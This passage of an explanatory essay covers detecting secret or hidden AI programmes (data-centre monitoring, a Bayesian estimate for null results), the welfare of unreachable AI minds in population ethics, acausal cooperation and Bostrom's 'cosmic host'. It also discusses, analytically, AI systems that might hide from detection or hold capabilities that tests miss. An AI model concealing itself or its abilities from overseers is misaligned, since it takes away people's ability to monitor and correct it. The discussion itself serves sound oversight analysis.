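Epoch AI's public database covered 13 of the largest American sites when it began, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. It has since grown, and Epoch's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on a Huawei site at Horinger in China. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that the firm SemiAnalysis does similar work for paying clients. But the sites that Epoch had identified contained only 15% of the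 world's frontier chips, partly because Epoch concentrated on the largest sites.

Finding a data centre also doesn't tell us what is running inside. From above, a data centre used to train a secret AI may look just like one that serves ordinary customers. An advanced AI could therefore be running in a publicly known data centre, where a search for unknown ones would miss it.

People provide a different kind of evidence because they may know what a building is for. Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews among the ways to learn about secret projects. Large purchases may also attract attention. If a chip costs $30,000, 10,000 of them cost $300 million, and somebody has to approve that budget.

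A rival's spies might know about a secret AI programme long before voters do. Kokotajlo notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, stayed secret from the US Congress but not from the Soviet Union. So a lack of public reports is weaker evidence that no such programme exists than a rival intelligence agency's failure to find one would be.

### If the system needs little hardware

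These physical traces are weaker when there are fewer chips. The table combines details from Koopmanschap and Barten with a rough estimate of how long each site would take to do the 10²⁶ operations in SB 53's threshold. The estimate is based on an H100 doing 10¹⁵ operations a second at full capacity, and on training using 40% of that capacity.

| H100 chips | Power | Time for 10²⁶ operations | What is visible from outside |
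|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | About 10 months | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 8 years | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 79 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. The sample is small, but the reason for the difference is clear. The world probably has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, whereas millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as a site with 100 chips.

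With today's methods, training a frontier model in a reasonable time requires a site that is probably large enough to notice. Better algorithms could change this by reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Running a finished model also takes far less computing than training it.

The 2024 post went much further, suggesting that clever enough programming might fit an AGI onto a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a credit card. Nobody has shown that this is possible. If it were, the AGI would need hardly any staff and no distinctive building, unusual supply of electricity or large order of chips. We could then notice it only through its results or its makers' activities while developing it.

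### A worked example

Suppose we start with a 10% chance that some state has built an advanced AI in secret. If it has, we think there is a 70% chance that the programme needed a large site. We give outsiders a 60% chance of discovering a large programme and recognising what it is, but only a 5% chance for a small one. These numbers are invented, but they let us calculate the overall detection probability:

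d = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.435

If nobody has found such a programme, the rule for null results gives

0.1 × (1 − 0.435) / (1 − 0.1 × 0.435) ≈ 0.059

The probability falls from 10% to about 6%. It would have fallen to about 4% if we had been certain that the programme needed a large site, and to about 9.5% if we had been certain that it needed only a small one.

If a programme exists, finding nothing also raises the chance that it is small from 30% to about 50%, because we would probably have found a large one. The overall chance that a small programme exists hardly changes, going from 3% to just under 3%, so this rise is not evidence that states are running small secret programmes.

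### A system that no human knows about

An AI that no human knows about still has to run on somebody's computers. If it used a lot of them, the owner would probably notice that they were busy or that the electricity bill was higher than expected. If it used only a few, we would have to detect it by its effects.

Some people have suggested looking for a hidden AI among anonymous investors who beat the market for too long, new accounts that defeat everyone at online games, or lone programmers who publish excellent code impossibly fast. This would produce many false alarms. A successful investor may have been lucky or had inside information, and a fast programmer is now probably a person using a public model. We also couldn't conclude much from finding nothing, because a hidden AI might not trade, play games or publish code.

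The unknown AI might instead be a model we already know that is much more capable than anyone has realised. This is easier to believe, because nobody would have to hide its chips, building or electricity use. Tests can find abilities that nobody expected, but Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A low test score is therefore weaker evidence of low ability than it would be with reliable tests. Unlike developers, most outsiders can't test unreleased models.

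### Could a clever enough AI hide perfectly?

Finding nothing is not evidence for an AI that leaves no trace, even if a clever enough AI could hide that well, as people sometimes argue. The detection probability of such an AI is zero, so we would find nothing whether or not it existed. As with quiet AI in space, ruling out AIs that we would have noticed can slightly raise its probability, but this raises the probability that there is no unknown AI in the same proportion.

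Imagining a cleverer AI doesn't make a hidden one more likely. A cleverer AI might be better at hiding, but we would also need reason to think it exists. If there were a 5% chance that an unknown AI existed and a 20% chance that such an AI would leave no trace, the chance of both would be 1%. Assuming the AI is clever enough to hide with certainty raises the 20% to 100%, but the 5% must then be replaced by the smaller chance that an AI that clever exists. Someone who keeps adding abilities to explain each failed search is defending the AI the way Sagan's imaginary friend defended his invisible dragon.

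Unless a perfectly hidden AI appeared suddenly at full ability, people or an earlier system must have trained it before it was clever enough to hide. That training would have used chips and electricity, and people might remember it. Either nobody noticed any of this, or people saw the training and misunderstood what it produced. In the second case, the AI came from a known project, and its developers might still discover what it can do by testing it again.

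## Does the welfare of minds beyond our reach count?

Suppose a conscious AI beyond the cosmological horizon will be miserable for the next billion years. It will never affect us, and we can do nothing to help it. Someone who says that its misery counts might mean that the misery makes the world worse, or that it gives us a reason to do something. The misery could make the world worse even if it gives us no reason to do anything.

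If misery is bad at all, it is hard to deny that this AI's misery makes the world worse. If pain is bad 16 billion light-years away, it is also bad 17 billion light-years away. In *Problems of Population Theory*, McMahan quotes the philosopher L. W. Sumner, who held that effects on people's welfare are "equally real regardless of where and when they occur".

But a reason to act has to favour one option over another, and this AI will be equally miserable whatever we do. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, takes the same position on the distant past. It matters morally whether the ancient Egyptians were happy, yet our decisions today should not depend on it. We can hope that a distant AI is happy, and be sorry if it isn't, without having any reason to act. (Whether its existence would make us less important is a different question, because importance isn't the same as value.)

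On some theories, however, minds that we can't affect still change which of our own options is best.

### Which AIs could have welfare

An AI has welfare only if its life can go well or badly for the AI itself. Intelligence is not enough, since losing a game presumably doesn't make a chess program worse off. In *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, Lee argues that welfare requires phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the AI. On this view, a superintelligence that filled a thousand galaxies without feeling anything would add no welfare to the universe. The main alternative view is that having interests or goals is enough, so an unconscious AI would be better off if it achieved its goals.

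People who agree that consciousness is necessary for welfare can still disagree about what makes a conscious life go well. If only experiences matter, a contented AI is doing well even if all its achievements are illusions, but if real achievement matters too, that AI may be doing badly. Nobody knows whether a computer can be conscious, and the lack of detected signals from space doesn't help us find out. The rest of the argument assumes that the distant AIs are conscious and that we can measure their welfare on the same scale as ours, with zero for a life that is neither good nor bad.

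### A ship that never reports back

*Belief in the Implied Invisible* ends with a ship launched at almost the speed of light towards a very distant cluster of galaxies. By the time the colonists arrive, they will be too far away for their messages ever to reach us. Yudkowsky asks whether the effort would be worthwhile purely for the sake of the people who will live happily there. One reader reversed the question and asked whether the passengers should worry that the Earth would stop existing during their journey.

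Suppose a ship carrying conscious AIs will leave Earth whatever we do, and an engineer finds a fault that would leave them in constant pain after they arrive. She can fix it in an hour. Nobody on Earth will ever find out how the AIs are doing, and they will never be able to thank or punish her. She still has a strong reason to fix the fault, because of what it would do to them. So the AIs' welfare counts if we can affect them, even if they can't affect us.

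Another reader pointed out that we can't interact with our own future selves either. If you eat dinner tonight, you will be less hungry tomorrow, but your future self can't do anything for you in return.

Yudkowsky's original question is harder because it also asks whether we have any reason to create happy lives. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer proposes that the suffering in a life gives us a reason that can require us not to create it, whereas the happiness in a life gives us only a reason that can permit us to create it. Pummer could therefore say that nobody has to launch the ship for the colonists' sake, but that anyone who does launch it has a strong reason to fix the fault first. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible would disagree about the launch, but they would also disagree if the colony were in the next valley, so the dispute doesn't depend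 on whether the colonists can contact us.

### Obligations and mutual dealings

Some theories tie obligations to relationships or to cooperation. If morality is a set of rules that we accept because we all gain when others accept them too, the engineer seems to owe nothing to AIs that can never do anything for her. (This assumes that cooperation requires contact, which some decision theorists deny.)

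McMahan notes that people use "obligation" both narrowly, for what we owe to particular individuals, such as someone we have made a promise to, and widely, for any moral reason to act. The engineer might owe the AIs nothing in the narrow sense and still have a strong moral reason to fix the fault. A theory that recognised no moral reasons outside mutual dealings would also let us bury poison that leaked and harmed only people born in 500 years' time, since they will never do anything for us. That seems a good enough reason to reject it, although relationships may still make some of our reasons stronger than others.

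Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, discusses the more limited claim that equality matters only within a society. He imagines two people, Rich and Poor, whose societies cannot communicate. You can either keep Rich at his present level or let him fall and raise Poor to the level he falls to. Poor would gain more than Rich would lose. Parfit thinks most of us would prefer to help Poor, partly because neither would then be worse off than the other. The example is persuasive, but you can reach both people in it, so it doesn't show that inequality between us and an AI that nobody can reach gives anyone a reason to act.

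### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

If nothing we do affects an AI, it seems we should be able to leave it out when we compare our options. Philosophers call this principle separability. Let X and Y be two populations we could bring about, and let Z be everyone who will exist in either case. Separability holds if X and Z together are better than Y and Z together exactly when X is better than Y.

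On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare. This view is separable, because the minds we can't reach add the same amount to the total whichever option we choose. The average view, on which the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare, is not separable. Suppose humanity can consist of either 10 billion people at welfare 60 or 20 billion at welfare 50, and there may also be a trillion AI minds we can't reach.

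| Unreachable AI minds | Average with 10 billion people at 60 | Average with 20 billion people at 50 | Better on the average view |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 50 | 10 billion people |
| A trillion at welfare 10 | 10.50 | 10.78 | 20 billion people |
| A trillion at welfare 100 | 99.60 | 99.02 | 10 billion people |

On the total view, a population of 20 billion is better in every row, because its total welfare is 1,000 billion units instead of 600 billion. On the average view, which population is better depends on the AIs, even though we can't do anything for them.

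Adding a group to a huge population changes the average roughly in proportion to the group's size times the gap between its welfare and the existing average. If the AIs are at 10, that gives 10 × 50 = 500 for the smaller humanity and 20 × 40 = 800 for the larger one. If they are at 100, both groups lower the average, and the larger one lowers it more. With enough AIs, the two options are about equally good when the AIs' welfare is 40. This result doesn't require a trillion AIs. At welfare 10, about 6.7 billion would bring both averages to 40, and any more would make the larger humanity better.

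McMahan gave a similar example in 1981. With 10,000 existing people at welfare level 1, adding 1,000 people at 50 gives a higher average than adding 100,000 at 5. If we then learn that a million people in the recent past were also at 1, adding the 100,000 gives the higher average. McMahan found it hard to see why the number of people in the Stone Age, and how well off they were, should affect whether someone has a child now. Parfit used ancient Egypt instead, writing that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children". Philosophers now call this the Egyptology objection.

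Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, extend the objection to aliens in galaxies too distant for us to communicate with them in a human lifetime. They think these aliens are no more relevant to our decisions about having children than the Egyptians are. If the average view were right, a discovery by radio astronomers could change how many children people ought to have.

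The average view also gives strange results when most lives are bad. In Parfit's "Hell Three", tyrants make most people's lives much worse than nothing and promise truthfully that any children will suffer slightly less. Having the children would raise the average, so the average view implies that people should have them. Miserable AIs in another galaxy could have the same effect. If a trillion of them had a welfare level of −50, adding people at −40 would be an improvement on the average view.

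Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, tries to defend the average view by averaging welfare separately over the people born in each period and then adding up the averages. The ancient Egyptians would then no longer affect the average for people born now, but AIs that came into existence at about the same time as us still would. Tarsney and colleagues add that, according to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events came first. On Grill's view, which of two populations is better could therefore depend on how fast the person comparing them is moving.

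On Grill's view, a change can be an improvement even if it makes everyone worse off. Suppose two people with welfare levels of 21 and 31 are born in one period, and one person with a level of 11 is born in the next. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If everyone loses one unit and the person who was at 21 is born in the second period instead, the averages become 30 and 15, which add up to 45.

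Still, the Egyptology objection doesn't prove that separability always holds. Tarsney and colleagues allow that someone might object only to inequality between people who trade with each other or belong to the same political community. This view violates separability without making ancient Egypt relevant. It wouldn't make an unreachable AI relevant either, because we have no such relationship with it.

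Wilkinson explains that separability also causes problems in some risky choices. Suppose a gamble creates 2 units of welfare with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on without limit. We can choose to play it only if a coin lands heads or only if it lands tails, and we get nothing if the coin lands the other way. These options are equally good. Now suppose that, whatever we choose, a distant galaxy will get exactly what we would get by choosing heads.

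If we choose heads, the two galaxies together have a 1/2 chance of getting 0, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. If we choose tails, the chances are the same except that the 0 becomes 2, so tails is better, but only because of a galaxy that we can't affect. Wilkinson thinks that a more careful version of the principle can avoid this problem. The example also depends on unlimited prizes, so it gives us little reason to consider distant AIs in ordinary decisions.

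### Very large background populations

One attraction of the average view is that it seems to avoid the total view's preoccupation with enormous future populations. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that it may not. They study the effect of a large background population, which consists of the beings whose existence and welfare our choices cannot change. As this population grows, they prove, the average view comes to rank our options in the same way as a critical-level view. On a critical-level view, a life with welfare w adds

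w − c

to the value of the world, where c is a fixed critical level. In this case, c is the average welfare of the background population. This is how we got 500 and 800 in the example with AIs at welfare 10. Because the view adds up a separate amount for each life, twice as many people at the same welfare matter twice as much.

The proof assumes that the number of beings is finite, that only welfare matters and that we can measure it in numbers. How large the background population has to be depends on the options being compared. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for views on which extra people matter less as the population grows, and for several views on which inequality is bad. These egalitarian views come to resemble prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are badly off. What they imply depends on the whole distribution of welfare in the background population,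 not only its average.

The main exception is a view that gives less weight to people the higher they rank in welfare, with the weights shrinking towards zero. It never comes to resemble any view that adds up a number for each life. On this view, adding one excellent life, only slightly below the best existing ones, would make some large populations so much worse that no number of even better lives could make up for it. Tarsney and Thomas call this the "Snobbish Conclusion" and say it seems crazy to them.

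The background population is large even without aliens. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals were alive at any time in the past 66 million years and that a tenth of them died each year, which gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals. If their average welfare was about zero, a trillion AIs at welfare 100 would raise the background average to only about 0.00015. If we weight the mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, they count as about 10¹³ humans, and the same AIs would raise the average to about 9. So a trillion AIs would matter a lot in practice only if each animal counts for much less than each AI.

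There could be many more AIs than that. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that the whole universe is at least 100 times as large as the part we could ever reach. If it contains many spacefaring civilisations, which they admit is speculative, at least 99% of them should be out of reach. The universe could be smaller than they estimate if it is flat and joins up with itself.

They then ask how much people alive today should sacrifice to reduce the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction. They assume that 10¹⁰ people are alive now at welfare 1, that 10¹⁷ future people at welfare 2 will exist if we avoid the catastrophe, that the risk is 50%, and that the background average is zero. The table, based on their results, shows how much the risk would have to fall to justify everyone alive giving up 1% of their welfare.

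| View | Background population | Cut in risk that is worth 1% of present welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 1 in 200 |
| Average | 10¹³ | 1 in 400,000 |
| Average | 10²⁰ | 1 in 2 billion |
| Total | Any size | 1 in 2 billion |

A background population of 10²⁰ could consist of past vertebrates, or mainly of a thousand alien civilisations, each as large as ours might become. With a population that large, someone who accepts the average view should care about extinction almost exactly as much as someone who accepts the total view.

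This changes if the others are happier than we will be. If the background average were 3 instead of 0, future humans at welfare 2 would lower the average, so on the average view it would be better if they never existed. Tarsney and Thomas say that the welfare of advanced alien civilisations could be very high, very low or anything in between. On the average view, then, we can't know whether human survival is good until we know how happy the aliens are, which is a good reason to reject that view.

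### If the minds may not exist

We don't know whether these AIs exist, and there is more than one way to apply the average view when we are uncertain. In the example of the trillion AIs at welfare 10, choosing the larger humanity raises the average by 0.29 if the AIs exist and lowers it by 10 if they don't. Someone who wants the highest expected average should therefore choose the larger humanity only if they are more than 97% sure that the AIs exist.

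Tarsney and Thomas mention another rule, which divides expected total welfare by the expected number of minds. Under this rule, a probability of 0.7% is enough, because it gives an expected 7 billion AIs. But they regard expected average welfare as the natural default. Their theorem extends to risky choices under that default only if a large background population is certain to exist, and we can be certain of past animals but not of distant AIs.

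The average view also requires us to count minds, whereas the total view requires us to know only how much welfare there is. If one AI runs a trillion copies of itself, it might be one mind or a trillion.

### Leaving the unreachable out

A supporter of the average view could average only over beings in our causal future, the part of the universe our actions could affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this abandons the appealing idea that we should make the world as a whole better. It also still leaves a large background population, since most of our choices barely change how many wild animals will live at each level of welfare over the next century.

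Their other objection is that people with identical values could work against each other. Suppose Ann can create one person at welfare 0, who will die before Ben acts, or one person at −1, who will live later. Ben can then create three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that person because they are in the past, and creates the one at 6. If she creates the person at −1, Ben creates the three at 5, because that gives an average of 3.5 instead of 2.5.

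Ann can foresee this, so she creates the person at −1, because the average over everyone she could affect will then be 3.5, rather than 3 if she creates the person at 0. Yet both of them would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three people at 5.

If we count everyone, other civilisations could manipulate us. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy create an astronomical number of small creatures with welfare near zero and send us the evidence. If we accepted the average view, we would have to act much as the Andromedans want. Tarsney and Thomas don't give this objection much weight, because others can exploit almost any agent in some way.

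### If the universe is infinite

If space is infinite and a fixed share of its regions contain AIs, there are infinitely many of them, and even the total view has a problem. Bostrom points out in *Infinite Ethics* that adding or subtracting a finite quantity doesn't change an infinite one. If the universe already contains infinite happiness and infinite misery, it seems that nothing we do can make it better or worse. *Infinities In Ethics* gives the example of whales, of which there will be infinitely many whether or not you save the ones here. Carlsmith notes in *On Infinite Ethics* (2022) that this is a problem even if we aren't sure about the physics, because any probability above zero is enough.

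The most promising reply is to compare the outcomes for each individual first, then add up the differences. Suppose you save someone's life, which gives them another 60 units of welfare. The difference is 60 for that person and 0 for everyone else, so the sum is 60 even though both outcomes have infinite total welfare. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, argue that many ways of extending the total view to an infinite universe support this kind of reasoning. If we can affect only a finite part of the universe, or can predict our effects only on a finite part, we can reason as if nothing else existed. Unreachable AIs then again make no difference to the comparison. They add that physics doesn't quite rule out actions with infinite predictable effects, and that those cases remain unsolved.

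Bostrom considers several other replies and concludes that they work only in part and have severe side effects. We could give less weight to distant welfare, but then an AI's misery would be less bad merely because it is far away. We could ignore very small probabilities, but that doesn't help if the universe is quite likely to be infinite. Or we could use hyperreal numbers, in which an infinite number plus 60 is larger than the infinite number alone.

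The average view also has a problem with infinite populations. Tarsney and Thomas suggest treating an infinite background as the limit of a large one and using its average as the critical level, but they note that it is unclear how to define that average. Suppose there are infinitely many AIs at welfare 10 and infinitely many at 100. If we count one of each in turn, the average approaches 55. If we count three at 10 for every one at 100, it approaches 32.5. In the example with 10 or 20 billion people, the better option changes when the average crosses 40, so the answer depends on the order in which we count.

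*Infinite, invariant, impartial consequentialism* proposes a similar remedy for infinite totals, adding up value according to its position in space and time. This makes location morally relevant, which many consequentialists dislike, but the paper argues that no rule for ranking infinite worlds can have every feature we want. If we calculated averages this way too, rearranging infinitely many distant AIs could change how many people there should be on Earth, even if every AI's life went as before.

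## Could it change what we should do without any contact?

Even if we and an AI can never affect each other, it might make decisions in much the same way as we do. Some decision theorists think this similarity alone could give us a reason to act differently, because our choices would be evidence about what it chooses.

### A near-copy in another room

Suppose someone makes a near-copy of you and puts it in another room. Each of you can either keep $1 or send the other $10. You can't communicate, and each of you cares only about your own money.

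| | The copy sends $10 | The copy keeps $1 |
|---|---|---|
| You send $10 | You get $10 | You get nothing |
| You keep $1 | You get $11 | You get $1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting (here, keeping the dollar) whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

Under causal decision theory, you should choose the action with the best effects. Your choice has no effect on the copy's, and keeping the dollar leaves you $1 richer in either column, so you should keep it. The copy presumably reasons the same way, and you each get $1 instead of $10.

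Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If you are 90% sure that the copy will choose as you do, sending the dollar gives you an expected $9. Keeping it gives you the dollar plus a 10% chance of $10, for an expected $2. Sending is better whenever the chance that the copy chooses as you do is above 55%.

This requires no mysterious influence. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who compared such a choice to dividing 507 by 13. Two people who do the division correctly both get 39, although neither causes the other's answer.

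A causally isolated AI is like the copy, only further away. Under causal decision theory, your actions don't change the chance of anything it does, so its choices give you no reason to prefer one option to another. (On the average view of welfare, its existence as part of the background population could still change how your options compare.) Under evidential decision theory, its choices can matter if your choice is evidence about them and you care what it does.

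### If causal decision theory is right

If causal decision theory is right, as many philosophers believe, cooperating with an isolated AI is pointless. They often defend the theory using Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone and leave a second box holding a small prize. Your choice can't change what is already in the closed box, so under causal decision theory you should take both. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and about 20% favoured taking only the closed one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

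Critics also object that under evidential decision theory, people would avoid an act because it is a sign of a bad outcome, even if it doesn't cause that outcome. In an example from Yudkowsky, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. A gene causes the abscesses and also makes people more likely to chew gum. Chewing protects people whether or not they have the gene. Among carriers, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die, and among everyone else the figures are 8% and 11%. So it would be a mistake to avoid gum just because chewing is a sign of the gene.

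Oesterheld replies that the gene influences the choice, whereas you and the copy are carrying out the same reasoning. Some decision theories treat the two cases differently and recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating with the copy. Even evidential decision theory may recommend chewing, because the gene probably works through an urge to chew. If you decide by thinking about the study, your decision is little evidence about your genes, but it is still evidence about the copy, who is thinking about the same things.

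No experiment can settle the dispute. If you and the copy both send the money, a causal decision theorist will point out that the copy would have sent it anyway, so you could have had $11.

Causal decision theory allows cooperation in a special case. If you learn that somebody will copy you tonight, you can commit today to sending the money, which causes the copy to send it too. But this doesn't apply to AIs elsewhere, because nobody made them by copying you after you committed.

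Someone who is unsure which decision theory is right might cooperate because the stakes are higher under evidential decision theory. If they give that theory a 10% chance, an expected gain of 100 units under it outweighs a certain loss of 1 unit. This assumes that we can compare the stakes under both theories on one scale. The argument is also much less attractive if the chance is one in a billion and the stakes are large enough to make up for it, because our decisions would then depend on a theory we almost certainly reject.

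### Cooperation across a large universe

Oesterheld extends the reasoning about the copy to the whole universe. The idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. It goes as follows:

1. The universe probably contains a great many civilisations and AIs that we will never interact with.
2. Some of them think about choices like this one in the way we do, so our choice is evidence about theirs.
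3. Their goals differ from ours, but some of them care what happens in our part of the universe, and we may care what happens in theirs.
4. Each of us can sometimes do a lot for the others' goals at little cost to our own.
5. If we give some weight to their goals, we should therefore expect more of them to give weight to ours, which leaves all of us better off.

A distant AI can benefit us only if we care about what happens where it is. It can't send us anything, so it can only make its own surroundings more like what we want, for instance by preventing suffering there.

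In Oesterheld's example, a person who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world with little suffering left. They can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 unit to them, or build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere with other goals. Somewhere else, a person who cares about art lives in a world with plenty of art and a lot of suffering. If each helps the other's cause, both get far more of what they want.

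Suppose that cooperating costs you 1 unit of whatever you care about. You have N counterparts, and each one's cooperation is worth b to you. If you cooperate, the probability that each of them cooperates is higher by r than if you don't. You should then expect N × r more of them to cooperate, so it is worth cooperating if

N × r × b > 1

| Counterparts (N) | Rise in probability (r) | Value of each one's cooperation (b) | Expected gain | Cooperate? |
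|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.2 | No |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 million | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 2 | Yes |

The last row shows how a large number of agents can make up for a weak correlation. Oesterheld's own example is a billion agents who each become 1% more likely to cooperate, which gives ten million more cooperators.

People are rightly suspicious of arguments that multiply a tiny chance by a huge number, because the benefit almost never arrives. This argument avoids that problem if the correlations are independent of one another. With 1,000 counterparts and an r of 0.2, the number of extra cooperators would nearly always be between 160 and 240. But if the correlations were either all real or all illusory, there could be an 80% chance of no extra cooperators.

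### Whose choices are correlated with ours?

Alien minds may differ so much from ours that r is almost zero. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to ECL, accepts that the connection weakens as two agents differ in more important ways. And if you cooperate because of Oesterheld's argument, you learn nothing about agents who have never considered it or who reject it. Even people in similar circumstances may reason differently. Hofstadter ran a similar game with 20 friends and colleagues, and 14 defected.

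Isolation helps preserve the correlation. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who can predict the other players' choices almost perfectly and tells you that 18 of the other 19 will defect. You then learn hardly anything more about their choices from your own. Nobody can tell us what a distant AI has chosen, so our own choice may remain some of the best evidence we have.

A more serious problem is that our choices may be correlated mainly with those of agents who share our goals. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that this is plausible, and doubts that ECL should change what humans or early AIs do.

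Buhler's 2023 essay *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, which may no longer reflect the author's views, suggests that agents who decide alike also tend to have similar values. They usually decide alike because they share an origin, such as genes or experiences, and that origin also shapes what they value. Similarly, animals that look and behave alike are more likely to be relatives than to have evolved separately. In Buhler's example, Alice's choice after lunch is clearly more likely to match her choice before lunch than the choice of a random alien who accepts ECL. But there may be vastly more aliens, so we also need to compare the total number of likely matches.

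The formula so far leaves out counterparts who share your values. When one of them cooperates, it gives up 1 unit of something that you wanted too. Suppose the example where cooperating was worth 2 and cost 1 also includes 20 such counterparts, with the same r of 0.2. If you cooperate, you can expect four more of them to cooperate, so the total cost rises to 5 and cooperation is no longer worthwhile. A larger universe doesn't change this. With a million times as many counterparts of both kinds, the gain would be 2 million and the cost about 4 million.

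Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) derives the general version of this condition. In a large universe, the loss from your own action hardly matters. The decision depends on whether you expect to gain more from agents with other values than you lose through agents who share yours. Large numbers can therefore make a weak correlation important, but they can't make a trade worthwhile if the expected loss exceeds the expected gain. This makes DiGiovanni's objection the hardest one for people who already reject causal decision theory.

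Treutlein also studies how quickly the benefits shrink as you become less confident that your counterparts have different values. Suppose there are two causes, and x units of resources spent on either produce √x units of good. Everyone has one unit of resources and gives a share x to the other cause. If you think there is a chance p that any given counterpart supports the other cause, and its supporters think the same about yours, the expected good that each counterpart does for your cause is

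(1 − p)√(1 − x) + p√x

| Chance that a counterpart supports the other cause | Best share to give | Gain compared with giving nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.6% |

When p is small, halving it cuts the gain to roughly a quarter. The gain shrinks more slowly if returns on resources diminish faster than they do here.

### Helping agents whose values we don't know

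Buhler accepts ECL in theory but thinks we can't apply it. We would need to know what our counterparts value, how common each set of values is and which actions would help. If we guess wrong, we give something up and may get nothing in return.

Oesterheld thinks we can get at least weak evidence about these values by studying how biological and cultural evolution shape goals. In the meantime, he recommends things that many agents might want, such as cooperation, moral reflection and respect for a plurality of values. He also wants future superintelligences to reason correctly about decision theory, since they will be better than we are at working out how to help distant agents. This is a reasonable answer as long as the actions require little sacrifice or are worth doing anyway, but it would be a poor reason to give up something important now.

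Even agents who knew one another's values would have to settle on a compromise without discussing it. Treutlein shows that they can get the most out of cooperating only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's goals, but each agent may prefer a different weighting. Treutlein suggests that they might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains. But sometimes a subgroup could do better by leaving the compromise and cooperating only with one another.

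Agents may also differ in how strongly their choices are evidence about one another's. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden looks for a joint policy that would still benefit everyone. To find one, he has to estimate how much influence other agents think they have on him and on each other, which we also can't observe.

These problems don't refute ECL, but they make it hard to use. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists research on ECL, some of it the centre's own, and says the topic is not currently one of the centre's research priorities.

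### The cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, considers a broader way unseen minds could matter. He defines the cosmic host as the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. These might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, beings who run our world as a simulation, or a god. Bostrom thinks there probably is a host and that it may have norms, as clubs and countries do.

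He gives both prudential and moral reasons to respect such norms. The prudential reason is that our interests might depend, directly or indirectly, on whether we follow them. For the moral reason, he compares our situation to sharing a sleeping compartment on a train with several people who all want the window open. You may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it against their wishes. On some views of ethics, the host would also be more likely than we are to know what is right.

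Bostrom therefore thinks we have reason to make any superintelligence we build a "good cosmic citizen", one that respects the host's norms and cooperates widely. A superintelligence could work out those norms and act on them far better than we can, so he also suggests that the host may dislike delays that make it much more likely we never build one.

Most of his possible hosts do interact with us, or might do so later.

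| Possible member of the host | Interaction with us |
|---|---|
| Someone running our world as a simulation | Yes, because our world depends on their computer even if they never intervene |
| A god | Possibly, during our lives or after death |
| An alien civilisation that meets us later | Not yet |
| A superintelligence that we build | Not yet |
| A distant superintelligence that only reasons about us | None |

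A distant superintelligence could influence us only indirectly. It would have to predict what we do and treat something we care about in its own region better or worse depending on that prediction. We would have to know this and take it into account. Unlike ECL, this requires each side to have a model of the other, though the two may think very differently.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) explains how two programs that read each other's source code can provably cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, even if they aren't copies of each other. A computer has checked proofs of this kind. But we can't read the code of an AI beyond all contact, and it can't examine us, so each side would have to infer what the other is like from general knowledge.

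*Acausal normalcy* suggests that asking what many civilisations would value overall would be more efficient than making separate deals with each. This is closer to Bostrom's idea of cosmic norms, and it requires less knowledge of any one civilisation, though still some idea of what most of them want. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that Bostrom's framework relies on poorly supported assumptions about the motives of advanced AIs and aliens, and about whether they would come to think alike.

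Bostrom's appendix shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose attempts to give AI the intended goals often fail, and all the failures produce AIs with the same goal. If the host consists mostly of such AIs, it may want our attempt to fail too. If failures instead produce AIs with different, competing goals that demand ever more resources, the host may want us to succeed. We have no good way to tell which is true. The host's possible preferences therefore give us little guidance on this choice, whereas people on Earth have strong and familiar reasons to want AI with the intended goals.

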